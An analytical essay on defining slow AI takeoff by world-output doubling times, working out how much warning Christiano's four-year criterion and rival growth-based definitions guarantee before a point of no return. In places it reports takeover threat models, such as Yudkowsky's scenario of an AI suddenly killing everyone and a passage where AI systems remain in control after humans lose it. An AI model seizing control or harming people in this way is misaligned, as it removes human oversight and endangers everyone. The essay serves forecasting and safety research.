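# Slow takeoff defined by economic doubling times: how much warning it implies

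## Takeoff, world output and the idea of a response window

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. People who study takeoff disagree about how long it would last and what the world would look like during it. The length matters because it limits who could influence the outcome. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could do so during a ten-year transition, but not during a ten-day one.

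People commonly measure takeoff speed either by how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another or by how fast the world economy grows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known economic measure in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Many readers have taken a slow takeoff in this sense to mean years of visible warning, but whether it does depends on what the definition requires and on when people would lose the chance to act.

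### World output and doubling times

World output, also called gross world product (GWP), is the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. "Final" goods are those that reach their last buyer, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it isn't counted separately. The inflation adjustment removes increases that come only from higher prices, so when world output doubles, the world is producing twice as much in total.

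World output is growing by about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* projected growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027. By July the Fund had changed these to 3.0% and 3.4%, according to the Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026*. Conflict in the Middle East was slowing growth, and AI-related demand partly offset this. AI therefore already affects the forecasts, but the projected growth rate is still ordinary.

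Growth compounds, so each year's increase builds on the last. If output grows at a steady annual rate g, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3%), it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after four years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.13 |
| 9% | about 8 years | 1.4 |
| 19% | about 4 years | 2 |
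| 41% | about 2 years | 4 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

These are average rates. An economy that grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and then 30% also doubles in four years, though it grows three times as fast in the last year as in the first.

Nobody alive has seen the world economy double in four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example of how it could happen. Suppose that fully automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built factories, but that only three quarters did so while the rest made other things. The number of factories would then grow by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling roughly every two and a half. The example leaves out the rest of the economy, but it shows the mechanism. Human labor cannot double in two years, but once it is no longer the bottleneck, the economy can grow as fast as machines can make more machines.

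### Christiano's four-year criterion

In a February 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles", and as fast otherwise. He extended the pattern to slower growth, writing that in a slow takeoff "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc."

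The word "complete" matters because every takeoff would pass the test if the two intervals could overlap. Any year in which output doubles falls within several four-year intervals, and output also at least doubles over each of those unless it shrinks in the other years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) therefore takes the criterion to mean that the longer doubling must finish before the shorter one begins. That means world output must grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years before the start of a year in which it grows by 100%.

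Christiano wanted his definition to capture the order of events. He argued that before there is AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by 100% a year, there will be AI powerful enough for growth of perhaps 50%, and that the gap between the two is likely to be years rather than months or decades. He chose world output as a proxy for other large effects, including military advantage. If he is right, weaker AI will have visibly transformed the world before the most powerful systems arrive, and most people will probably already be alarmed. He was arguing against a picture in which the world still looks much as it did in 2018 when somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Whether weaker AI would transform the economy first is much disputed.

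The criterion is easy to meet by historical standards. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC for any time when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found one apparent case, between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years and had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. A probable second case coincides with the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not among the cases found, so it counts as slow by this criterion. Figures for the ancient world are close to guesswork, and two cases are limited evidence. Still, an AI takeoff that failed the test would have few precedents in the economic record.

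The criterion also presupposes that world output will eventually double in a single year. If growth peaks at 10% a year, there is no takeoff to classify as slow or fast. This has probably confused attempts to forecast slow takeoff. On the prediction site Metaculus, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) stood at 57% when 221 people had made forecasts. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), which covers the definition's companion clause, stood at 61% with 45 forecasters. But Metaculus forecasters gave only a 43% chance that world output would double in any four-year interval before 2050. Meeting the criterion by 2050 requires such an interval, so the 57% cannot be the probability of meeting it by then unless the two groups of forecasters disagree. More likely, many forecasters were estimating the chance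 that a four-year doubling would finish before a one-year doubling, assuming growth ever gets that fast.

### What "slow" does not mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the same terms differently, to describe how long a machine takes to go from roughly human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that the speed of takeoff affects which responses are feasible. Governments can study a technology, debate it and change failed policies over decades, but they can do almost nothing over a weekend.

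Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output is followed by a one-year doubling. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff lasting five years would be moderate. Christiano's scale measures output and Bostrom's measures ability, so there is no exact conversion between them, but a reader who applies Bostrom's sense of "slow" to Christiano's criterion will expect far more time than it implies. Definitions also complicate forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement among these forecasts to different definitions and targets. Some forecasters predict when a technical capability will arrive, while others predict when it will be deployed or when society will be transformed.

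More recent estimates of capability alone are also short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses this estimate. The researcher Tom Davidson, modeling what people had been calling a slow takeoff, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which nobody would want to do even though each point on the slope is only slightly lower than the one next to it.

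The criterion sets no calendar date, so a slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one in 2080. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon admits to having misread "slow" for a long time and expects policymakers to do the same. Raemon also weakly suspects that a slow, or smooth, takeoff would on average take less calendar time, because AI would help build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end. This is an argument about mechanisms with no data behind it, but the complaint about the word does not depend on it. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", which would not suggest a length of time.

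The doubling-time criterion specifies only the order in which growth rates occur. Whether a slow takeoff would leave time to prepare also depends on when people would notice the growth and how long they would keep the power to do anything about it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a widely read account of the debate, says slow takeoff matters because it will become obvious that a frightening transformation is under way before the situation is desperate, and there will be time to prepare. That reassuring interpretation may turn out to be true, but it does not follow from the criterion alone.

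### Four dates and useful notice

The response window is the period in which people can still act to change how the AI transition turns out. It closes at the point of no return, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, defines as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", though he says it will more likely be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future. It need not be dramatic. Kokotajlo thinks it could come when a dangerous system is deployed or finishes training, or even years earlier, if less advanced AI has already sent events off course.

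The response window is open now. Governments can already pass laws, and companies can already decide not to build something. What matters for a definition based on growth is how much of the window remains once growth figures show that something has changed. Working that out means keeping four dates apart:

- the date when AI becomes capable of the work that would speed up the economy;
- the date when growth in fact accelerates;
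- the recognition date, when the available data first show that growth has left its old trend;
- the point of no return.

AI capability can advance much faster than the economy grows, because a new technology starts from a small base. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case where AI output adds directly to human output and triples every year. When AI produces 1% as much as humans do, a year of tripling adds about 2% to world output, which is easy to mistake for a good year of ordinary growth. Once AI produces as much as humans do, the same tripling doubles the world economy.

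Adoption takes time as well. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labor was 2116. The 69-year gap shouldn't be taken too literally, since a change in framing alone can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, but it suggests that the researchers don't expect the technology's economic effects to follow automatically from what it can do.

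Recognition then comes after acceleration, because statisticians need time to compile the figures and one fast year might be a rebound from a recession. These three dates therefore come in a fixed order, but the point of no return has no fixed place among them. Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a loss of control would both result from advances in AI, possibly from different advances, each with its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the capabilities behind them are closely related and that the delays are similar. In his view, the point of no return could come years before growth accelerates, years after, or at any time in between.

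Useful notice is the time from the recognition date to the point of no return, and it is negative if recognition comes later. Suppose growth leaves its old trend at the start of 2031 and this becomes visible in the data in mid-2032. If the point of no return comes in mid-2035, useful notice is three years. If it comes at the start of 2032, useful notice is minus six months, even though the economy has by then been accelerating for a year. If people lose control gradually between mid-2031 and mid-2033, useful notice is a range from minus one year to plus one year.

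If the number is negative, anyone who waited for the growth figures waited too long, though people may have learned of the danger from something other than output. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deals with a similar quantity, the time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and it separates a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact on the world.

Any definition of takeoff based on economic growth raises two questions. What minimum period does it guarantee, and does that period coincide with the time when action can still work?

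## How much warning the four-year criterion guarantees

Christiano's criterion requires at least four years between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. Growth has to look unusual to someone watching the growth rate for only about ten months of that time, and even that minimum assumes growth doesn't slow down once it has begun to rise. The calculations below are original and use only the wording of the definition, arithmetic and a few logarithms.

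### What "before" has to mean

If "before" means only that the four-year doubling starts earlier than the one-year doubling, or only that it finishes earlier, the two intervals can overlap. Very few takeoffs would then fail the test, as an extreme case shows.

Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year through the end of 2034, then doubles during 2035 at a steady growth rate. Output more than doubles over the four years from 2032 to 2035 (1.03³ × 2 = 2.19), and that period starts three years before the one-year doubling does. This world therefore meets the four-year criterion if the four-year doubling only has to start before the one-year doubling, even though hardly anyone would call it a slow takeoff.

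The path also passes if the criterion compares only the dates when the intervals end. If the four-year interval is moved a month earlier, so that it runs from the start of December 2031 to the end of November 2035, output still grows by a factor of 2.07. The interval can move about seven weeks earlier and still contain a doubling. Any path where output rises continuously passes in the same way, because a four-year interval that ends slightly early loses only a little of the fast growth and has three extra years of growth to make up for it. A path would fail only if all the growth happened in a single instant.

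The companion question on Metaculus has this problem because it compares when the two doublings end. It asks whether an eight-year doubling will "complete before a 2-year doubling does". Taken literally, the question would resolve as yes for almost any economy that grew smoothly into a two-year doubling.

Everything below therefore uses AI Impacts' stricter reading, in which the four-year doubling has ended by the time the one-year doubling starts. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also states the criterion this way, with the four-year doubling coming "before the start of the first 1-year GWP doubling".

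### Four years from start to start

If the four-year doubling starts at time a, measured in years, it ends at a + 4. The criterion requires it to end by the time the first one-year doubling starts, so the one-year doubling can't start before a + 4 or finish before a + 5.

If the four-year doubling starts at the beginning of 2031, the first one-year doubling can start no earlier than the beginning of 2035 and finish no earlier than the end of that year. When it finishes, world output will be at least four times its level at the beginning of 2031, provided that output didn't fall between the two doublings.

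The criterion guarantees only that a four-year doubling ends by the time the first one-year doubling starts, and people can easily mistake this for a promise of time. One commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* remembers slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, because there would be time to fix things as AI gradually became more powerful. But the four years run from the start of the four-year doubling, which nobody would recognize at the time, and the one-year doubling can start as soon as the four-year doubling ends.

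The four-year doubling also doesn't have to be related to the takeoff. Suppose a boom in robotics doubles output between 2040 and 2044, growth falls back to 3% for thirty years, and output then suddenly begins to double every year. This takeoff counts as slow because a four-year doubling finished before it, even though that doubling gave no useful hint of the takeoff three decades later. AI Impacts found a similar case in its medieval figures. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But an earlier doubling had fit within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the episode didn't qualify as a fast takeoff.

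The criterion counts growth that only restores lost output, and world output has fallen before, between 1100 and 1300. If a war halved world output and rebuilding restored it within four years, the world would have completed a four-year doubling without producing more than it did before the war. If rebuilding took only one year, it would count as the first one-year doubling and settle the classification as slow or fast before any AI takeoff had begun.

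A milder form of this problem came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed betting on whether the world economy would ever grow by 10% in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a much more sudden takeoff than Christiano does, wanted to exclude a year of 10% growth that just followed a pandemic year with no growth. The wording of Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) would help. Its condition is that real world output is, for the first time, 25% higher than in *every* previous year, and a recovery to an old peak can't meet that. Christiano's criterion has no such safeguard, though adding one would be simple.

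### One abnormal year can be enough

Suppose output grows by 3% in each of three years, by just over 83% in the fourth year and by 100% in the fifth. Over the first four years it grows by a factor of 1.03³ × 1.8303, which is 2.00. The four-year doubling ends as the one-year doubling starts, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

For the first three of those four years, the economy grows at today's normal rate, so even perfect figures for world output at the end of the third year would show nothing unusual. In the fourth year it grows at 83% a year, adding a normal year's growth every eighteen days. The change would then be obvious, but the first one-year doubling would be less than twelve months away.

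Someone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish before warning anyone would do even worse. They would have no advance notice, because the four-year doubling finishes when the one-year doubling starts. That would be true even if statisticians could measure output instantly, which they can't.

One abnormal year is close to the shortest period possible, if growth never slows once it has begun to rise. Until the first one-year doubling starts, the economy can't be growing at an annual rate of more than 100%, because any year that began at such a rate, with no slowdown to follow, would itself be a doubling. So the best way to cram the abnormal growth into a short period is to keep growth at 3% for as long as possible and then run it just under 100%. If the fast stretch lasts t years, output doubles over the four years when

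(4 − t) × ln 1.03 + t × ln 2 = ln 2,

and this gives t ≈ 0.87, or a little over ten months.

If growth can come in bursts, the criterion doesn't guarantee even the ten months of warning. Output could grow by 3% a year for almost four years, jump by 80% on the last day, stay flat for a year and then double overnight. This would meet the criterion with only one day of abnormal growth before the one-year doubling began. No real economy behaves like this, so ten months is the more sensible figure, but it depends on an assumption about growth that the definition doesn't include.

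The classification can also go the other way, with years of obvious acceleration before a takeoff that counts as fast.

| Growth in successive years | Output over the last four years before the one-year doubling | Classification | Abnormal years before the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 83%, then 100% | × 2.00 | Slow | 1 |
| 19% for four years, then 100% | × 2.01 | Slow | 4 |
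| 18% for ten years, then 100% | × 1.94 | Fast | 10 |

Ten years of 18% annual growth would multiply world output more than fivefold and give people a decade to notice that something extraordinary was happening. But output doubles in four years only if growth averages 18.9%, so no four-year interval in that decade would qualify, and the takeoff would count as fast. This "fast" takeoff would still give more warning than the "slow" one in the first row.

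Such near misses may not be rare. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from his earlier 30%, with almost all of that probability in worlds quite close to the boundary. He also thought it fairly likely that some plausible measures of output would show a fast takeoff while others showed a slow one, depending on how people value AI research relative to other intellectual work. The choice of measure could then determine whether a takeoff counted as fast or slow without changing how much warning anybody had.

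### What the eight-year clause adds

Under Christiano's companion clause, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. If this clause holds in the same strict sense and output never falls, the guaranteed warning period more than doubles.

If the eight-year doubling starts at time c, it ends at c + 8, and the first two-year doubling can't start before then. Let the first one-year doubling start at b. Output didn't fall in the year before b, so it at least doubles over the two years starting at b − 1. The first two-year doubling therefore starts at b − 1 or earlier. Since it can't start before c + 8, b must be at least c + 9, so the eight-year doubling starts at least nine years before the first one-year doubling.

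Adding the extra year requires assuming that output never falls. If output dropped sharply just before the one-year doubling, it might not double over the two years together. The minimum would then be eight years, provided output does not fall afterwards.

Most of the nine years can again look normal. An eight-year doubling needs average growth of about 9% a year, but the growth need not be even. If growth never slows, it must stay below about 41% a year until the first two-year doubling begins. Repeating the earlier calculation with eight years in place of four and 41% in place of 100% gives at least 1.44 years of abnormal growth by the end of the eight-year doubling. At least one more year passes before the one-year doubling starts, so the minimum is about two years and five months.

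That is a real improvement on ten months, and the path with growth of 3%, 3%, 3%, 83% and 100% fails the eight-year clause if growth was ordinary beforehand. But a takeoff can meet the four-year criterion without meeting the eight-year clause, so knowing only that a takeoff will be slow in the four-year sense doesn't justify expecting the longer warning.

Christiano's "etc." suggests further clauses, such as a sixteen-year doubling before a four-year one. By the same reasoning, the sixteen-year doubling would have to start at least nineteen years before the one-year doubling. But a sixteen-year doubling takes average annual growth of only about 4.4%. If the world economy has already managed that over sixteen years, the clause is already satisfied and can't give any warning.

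### Two smooth paths

The examples so far use abrupt changes because those give the minimum warning. A steadily accelerating economy gives more warning and can meet the criterion without a kink in the curve. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* originally objected that the curve needed for a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling "just doesn't really make sense". Christiano replied that the objection was based on the wrong curve. Two simple families of curves show how much steady acceleration the criterion allows.

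#### The growth rate multiplies each year

Suppose first that the growth rate multiplies by a fixed number x every year. Growth is easiest to measure as the natural logarithm of the factor by which output rises, because these logarithms add up from year to year. At low rates the logarithm is almost the same as the percentage. For example, 3% growth is 0.0296. A one-year doubling is growth of ln 2, or about 0.693, in a year.

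Working backwards from that year, growth in the four preceding years was ln 2 divided by x, x², x³ and x⁴. Output at least doubles over those four years if

1/x + 1/x² + 1/x³ + 1/x⁴ ≥ 1.

Multiplying through by x⁴ gives 1 + x + x² + x³ ≥ x⁴. The two sides are equal when x is about 1.93, so a steadily accelerating takeoff still counts as slow even if its growth rate nearly doubles every year.

The same sum gives the length of the window. Four years of growth that start w years before the one-year doubling add up to ln 2 × (1 + x + x² + x³) / x^w. They amount to exactly one doubling when x^w = 1 + x + x² + x³, so

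w = ln(1 + x + x² + x³) / ln x.

| Growth rate multiplies each year by | Start of four-year doubling to start of one-year doubling | End of four-year doubling to start of one-year doubling | Time from 3% growth to the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.2 years | 5.2 years | 17.3 years |
| 1.5 | 5.2 years | 1.2 years | 7.8 years |
| about 1.93 (the limit) | 4.0 years | none | 4.8 years |
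| 2 | 3.9 years | they overlap, so the takeoff is fast | 4.6 years |

At the limit, growth in successive years is roughly 5%, 10%, 21%, 43% and 100%. If the growth rate doubles each year instead, the figures are 4%, 9%, 19%, 41% and 100%. The four-year criterion classifies the first takeoff as slow and the second as fast, but people living through them would have practically the same experience, and a finance minister could not tell them apart in time for it to matter. Both give considerably more warning than the slow takeoff with three years of 3% growth.

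The last column is probably more useful to someone thinking about preparation. A takeoff in which the growth rate multiplies by only 1.5 each year easily meets the four-year criterion, yet less than eight years pass between an ordinary year and the start of a year in which the world economy doubles.

#### Each doubling is shorter than the last

In the other family, each doubling of output takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If r is 1/2, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, so the window from the start of the four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling is 4 + 2 = 6 years. If r is 1/4, the one-year doubling directly follows the four-year doubling, and the window is four years.

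For other values of r, suppose the present doubling takes d years. It and all later doublings would together take d + dr + dr² + … = d/(1 − r) years. The formula then gives infinite output, so a real economy can't follow it all the way, but it only has to hold until the end of the first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling starts 4/(1 − r) years before the point of infinite output and the one-year doubling starts 1/(1 − r) years before it, so the window is 3/(1 − r) years.

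The window is at least four years whenever r, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before, is at least 1/4. This means the criterion allows each doubling to take up to four times as long as the next. If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, the window is twelve years.

These curves follow a standard growth equation, which David Roodman, who has modeled the history of world output, gives in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. The growth rate is s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast and needs half the time to double again. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before is r = 2^(−B), so the criterion holds as long as B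 is no more than 2.

The hypothesis discussed there was that growth had been roughly proportional to output for most of human history until the twentieth century. If an AI takeoff followed that pattern, the window would be six years. It might not, because the past pattern came from economies in which people did the work.

On these curves, growth becomes abnormal well before the first one-year doubling starts. The annual growth rate passes 6% about fifteen years before that point with r at 1/2, and about seven years before it with r at 1/4, the lowest value that meets the criterion. People who find slow takeoff reassuring seem to have figures like these in mind, but the figures depend on steady acceleration, which the criterion doesn't require.

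### Takeoffs that the criterion can't classify

All the windows above count back from the first one-year doubling, which may never happen even if AI transforms the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what US industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with no other improvement in technology, once production is concentrated in the sectors that matter most for self-replication. At its fastest, this economy would double in about a year. But some output goes to consumption instead of new machines, and even with moderate saving the doubling time is around two years.

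An economy that settled at a two-year doubling time would grow 32-fold in a decade without ever doubling in one year. The definition leaves unclear whether this is a slow takeoff. It could count as one, because a four-year doubling happened and no one-year doubling came first, or it could be left unclassified. The calculation shows that full automation alone might not produce a one-year doubling, but better technology could raise the limit, so one may still be possible.

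A catastrophe could also come first. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast. But world output measures what an economy produces for final buyers, and it's unclear whether the term still has a meaning when no buyers are alive. If it doesn't, there is no one-year doubling, and the criterion can't classify the takeoff as fast or slow.

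Yudkowsky also sketched a scenario that includes a four-year doubling. A group develops a sufficiently advanced successor to the GPT models of the time and uses it on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and permit more housing. World output doubles over four years, and developing an AI that can end the world takes another four. He thought everyone would still die, because the extra time wouldn't by itself teach anybody how to make the later system safe. That conclusion depends on his pessimism about AI alignment, which Christiano doesn't share, but no definition based on output can rule it out.

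Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any such catastrophe, but added that this "might be too late to be helpful". The criterion doesn't address that worry because it doesn't depend on when the point of no return comes. If a four-year doubling starts in 2031 and people lose control of AI at the beginning of 2033, the AI systems in control could still double output in 2035. The takeoff would count as slow because the four-year doubling started four years before the one-year doubling, but people could do nothing for the last two of those years.

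## Other definitions based on GDP growth and the windows they imply

Christiano's four-year criterion sorts takeoffs into two classes. Most other definitions based on GDP growth measure the time between a chosen start and end. This duration can describe the warning people get better than a yes-or-no test, but it guarantees no minimum warning unless someone sets a threshold.

### The doubling ratio

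In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson interprets Christiano's criterion in terms of the doubling ratio, which is the length of one doubling of output divided by the length of the next. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, and doesn't label ratios in between. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2.

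These labels apply to single ratios, so one takeoff can have several of them. The example above contains a fast ratio, a slow ratio and one without a label. Under the four-year criterion, the whole takeoff is slow because the two-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts.

A limit on the ratio of each doubling time to the next implies a minimum period only if it holds at every step. If the last ordinary doubling took 24 years and no ratio exceeds 2, the next four doublings take at least 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, so at least 22.5 years pass before the first doubling that takes a year or less. If the ratios only have to stay below 4, the minimum falls to 7.5 years. If even one ratio can be any size, there is no minimum, because a one-year doubling could immediately follow the 24-year one.

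Growth would look normal for part of the 22.5 years, because a 12-year doubling needs average growth of only 5.9% and could begin with several years at 3%. Davidson also didn't expect ratios this low throughout. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, then ratios slightly below 2. He thought it plausible that every ratio would be below 2, but gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, which would shorten a 24-year doubling time to less than three years.

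### From 5% to 20% annual growth

Davidson's other economic measure is the time world output growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent 3%, so reaching it would be a good sign that "crazy stuff is happening". He expects people to be struggling to keep up with developments at 20%. He concedes that both numbers are fairly arbitrary. He thinks the doubling ratio is less arbitrary but more abstract and harder to think about.

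He would not start timing a takeoff from growth that only makes up for a war or disaster. For example, world output grew by 5.8% in 2010 after falling by 0.7% in 2009, according to estimates compiled in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. A real boom can also make the timing start too early. In the same series, output grew by more than 5% in seven of the ten years from 1964 to 1973, with a peak of 7.3% in 1964, but growth then slowed and has still not reached 20%.

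This measure guarantees no minimum window, because growth could go from 3% to 83% between one year and the next. It would guarantee one if people agreed, for example, to call a takeoff slow only when growth takes at least five years to rise from 5% to 20%. Every slow takeoff would then provide at least five years by definition, and people would instead disagree about how likely a slow takeoff is.

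However, the measure ranks two awkward cases by how much notice people would get, which the four-year criterion does not. The "slow" takeoff with three ordinary years before a year of 83% growth passes 5% and 20% growth at almost the same time, while the "fast" one with a decade of 18% growth spends ten years between the two thresholds.

A variant of the measure ends when growth reaches 30% instead of 20%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same 30% threshold for "explosive growth". The variant always gives a longer duration, but that doesn't mean people find out any sooner. The added time comes at the end, when growth is already above 20% and, on Davidson's account, people are struggling to keep up.

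Davidson also suggests starting the clock when AI adds $5 trillion a year to world output, about 5% of the world economy. AI could do this while total growth still looks ordinary, so this start might come before growth reaches 5%. Measuring it would require separating AI's contribution from everything else.

He uses GDP because it correlates with military power, technological progress and the world's total productive capacity, but he gives more prominence to measures of what AI can do. In his growth model, even an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. He also warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities.

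### Growth thresholds tied to AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in an interview (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. World output would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, or grow about 32% a year. Cotra based the definition on impact to avoid arguments about what the software would look like or whether it would have feelings, and acknowledged that this makes the definition less concrete.

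Tenfold acceleration defines only an end point, so it gives a duration only if someone also picks a starting point, such as the last year of ordinary growth. Cotra's forecast estimated when developers could afford to train a single model that would transform the economy if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. It did not date the growth itself, and such a model could exist before growth had accelerated at all.

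Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) asks forecasters directly for the number of years between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. With 63 forecasters, the median was 4.2 years and the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.5 to 15 years. The median was later 3.4 years, with 65 forecasters.

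The wording doesn't settle whether a positive number means that the growth comes before AGI or after it. If the growth comes before, people would have about four years of extraordinary growth as a warning that AGI was coming. If it comes after, it would only confirm AGI's arrival about four years later. Under either reading, the middle half of the forecasts includes both orders, so the forecasts don't guarantee any warning.

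The growth may also never come. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is a forecasting question about whether world output will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The forecast stood at 58%, which leaves a 42% chance that a window ending when annual growth reaches 30% would still be open after 15 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

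Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes history as a series of "growth modes", each with a constant doubling time, in which the economy stays for long periods before moving to a much faster one, rather than as steady acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three such modes to estimates of world output since two million BC. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

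Hanson used the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a) to combine an old mode with output x and a new mode with output y. The economy switches to the bigger mode sharply if a is large and gradually if a is close to zero. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, while industry and farming helped each other.

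In this model, each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump were as large, world output would double about every one to two weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson put the next doubling time in days.

Hanson also worked through an example in which the transition is as gradual as the industrial one. The new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. "Noticeable" here means that the growth rate is 6% higher than it was. If growth had been 3%, it would rise to about 3.2%, a change too small for anyone to recognize as the start of a revolution.

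This transition would almost certainly fail the four-year criterion. The new mode's effect on growth is at least fifteen times as large in 2041 as in 2040. If that effect kept multiplying at close to that pace, growth would rise from 3.2% to more than 100% in about three years, leaving no time for a four-year doubling first.

Hanson's approach therefore guarantees no minimum warning, and the speed of the next mode depends heavily on the choice of model. When Hanson added the modes together, the same reasoning gave possible doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also an extrapolation, since world output has never doubled in less than about 15 years. Hanson also considered a milder possibility, in which the next mode has a doubling time of two years and the four-year criterion might not apply.

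### The definitions on the same three paths

The durations are easier to compare on smooth paths like those used earlier. Suppose the economy grows at a steady 3% a year, and then its growth rate starts rising by a constant factor each year until output doubles within one year.

| Definition | Guaranteed minimum | Growth rate × 1.2 a year | Growth rate × 1.5 a year | Growth rate × 1.93 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
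| Christiano: start of four-year doubling to start of one-year doubling | 4 years, if slow | 9.2 years | 5.2 years | 4.0 years |
| Davidson: 5% to 20% growth | None | 7.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Variant: 5% to 30% growth | None | 9.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Cotra: ordinary growth to ten times as fast | None | 12.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Davidson: largest doubling ratio | 22.5 years, if no ratio exceeds 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
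| Metaculus: gap between AGI and 25% growth | None; order can reverse | Depends on AGI's date | Depends on AGI's date | Depends on AGI's date |
| Hanson: new mode noticeable to new mode dominant | None | Different path | Different path | Different path |

The calculation of Davidson's durations treats 20% growth as exactly four times 5% growth, and 30% as six times. Measuring growth in logarithms, as the earlier calculations did, shortens the durations by at most a few months on the two faster paths and by about half a year on the slowest.

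All three takeoffs are slow by the four-year criterion, although the last barely qualifies. In the last one, growth rises from 5% to 20% in about two years. A slow takeoff therefore probably implies about two years of visibly strange growth rather than four.

Classifying the same takeoffs by the ratio between successive doubling times gives a different result. On the middle path, counting back from the start of the one-year doubling, the earlier doublings took 1.7, 8.0 and 23 years. The drop from 8.0 to 1.7 years is a ratio of 4.7, which Davidson would call fast. The four-year criterion doesn't depend on that ratio, since it requires only a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. The two definitions share a boundary of four to one only if the ratio is the same at every step. A takeoff that starts from a long period of 3% growth tends to have its largest ratio early, as the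 economy leaves the old trend.

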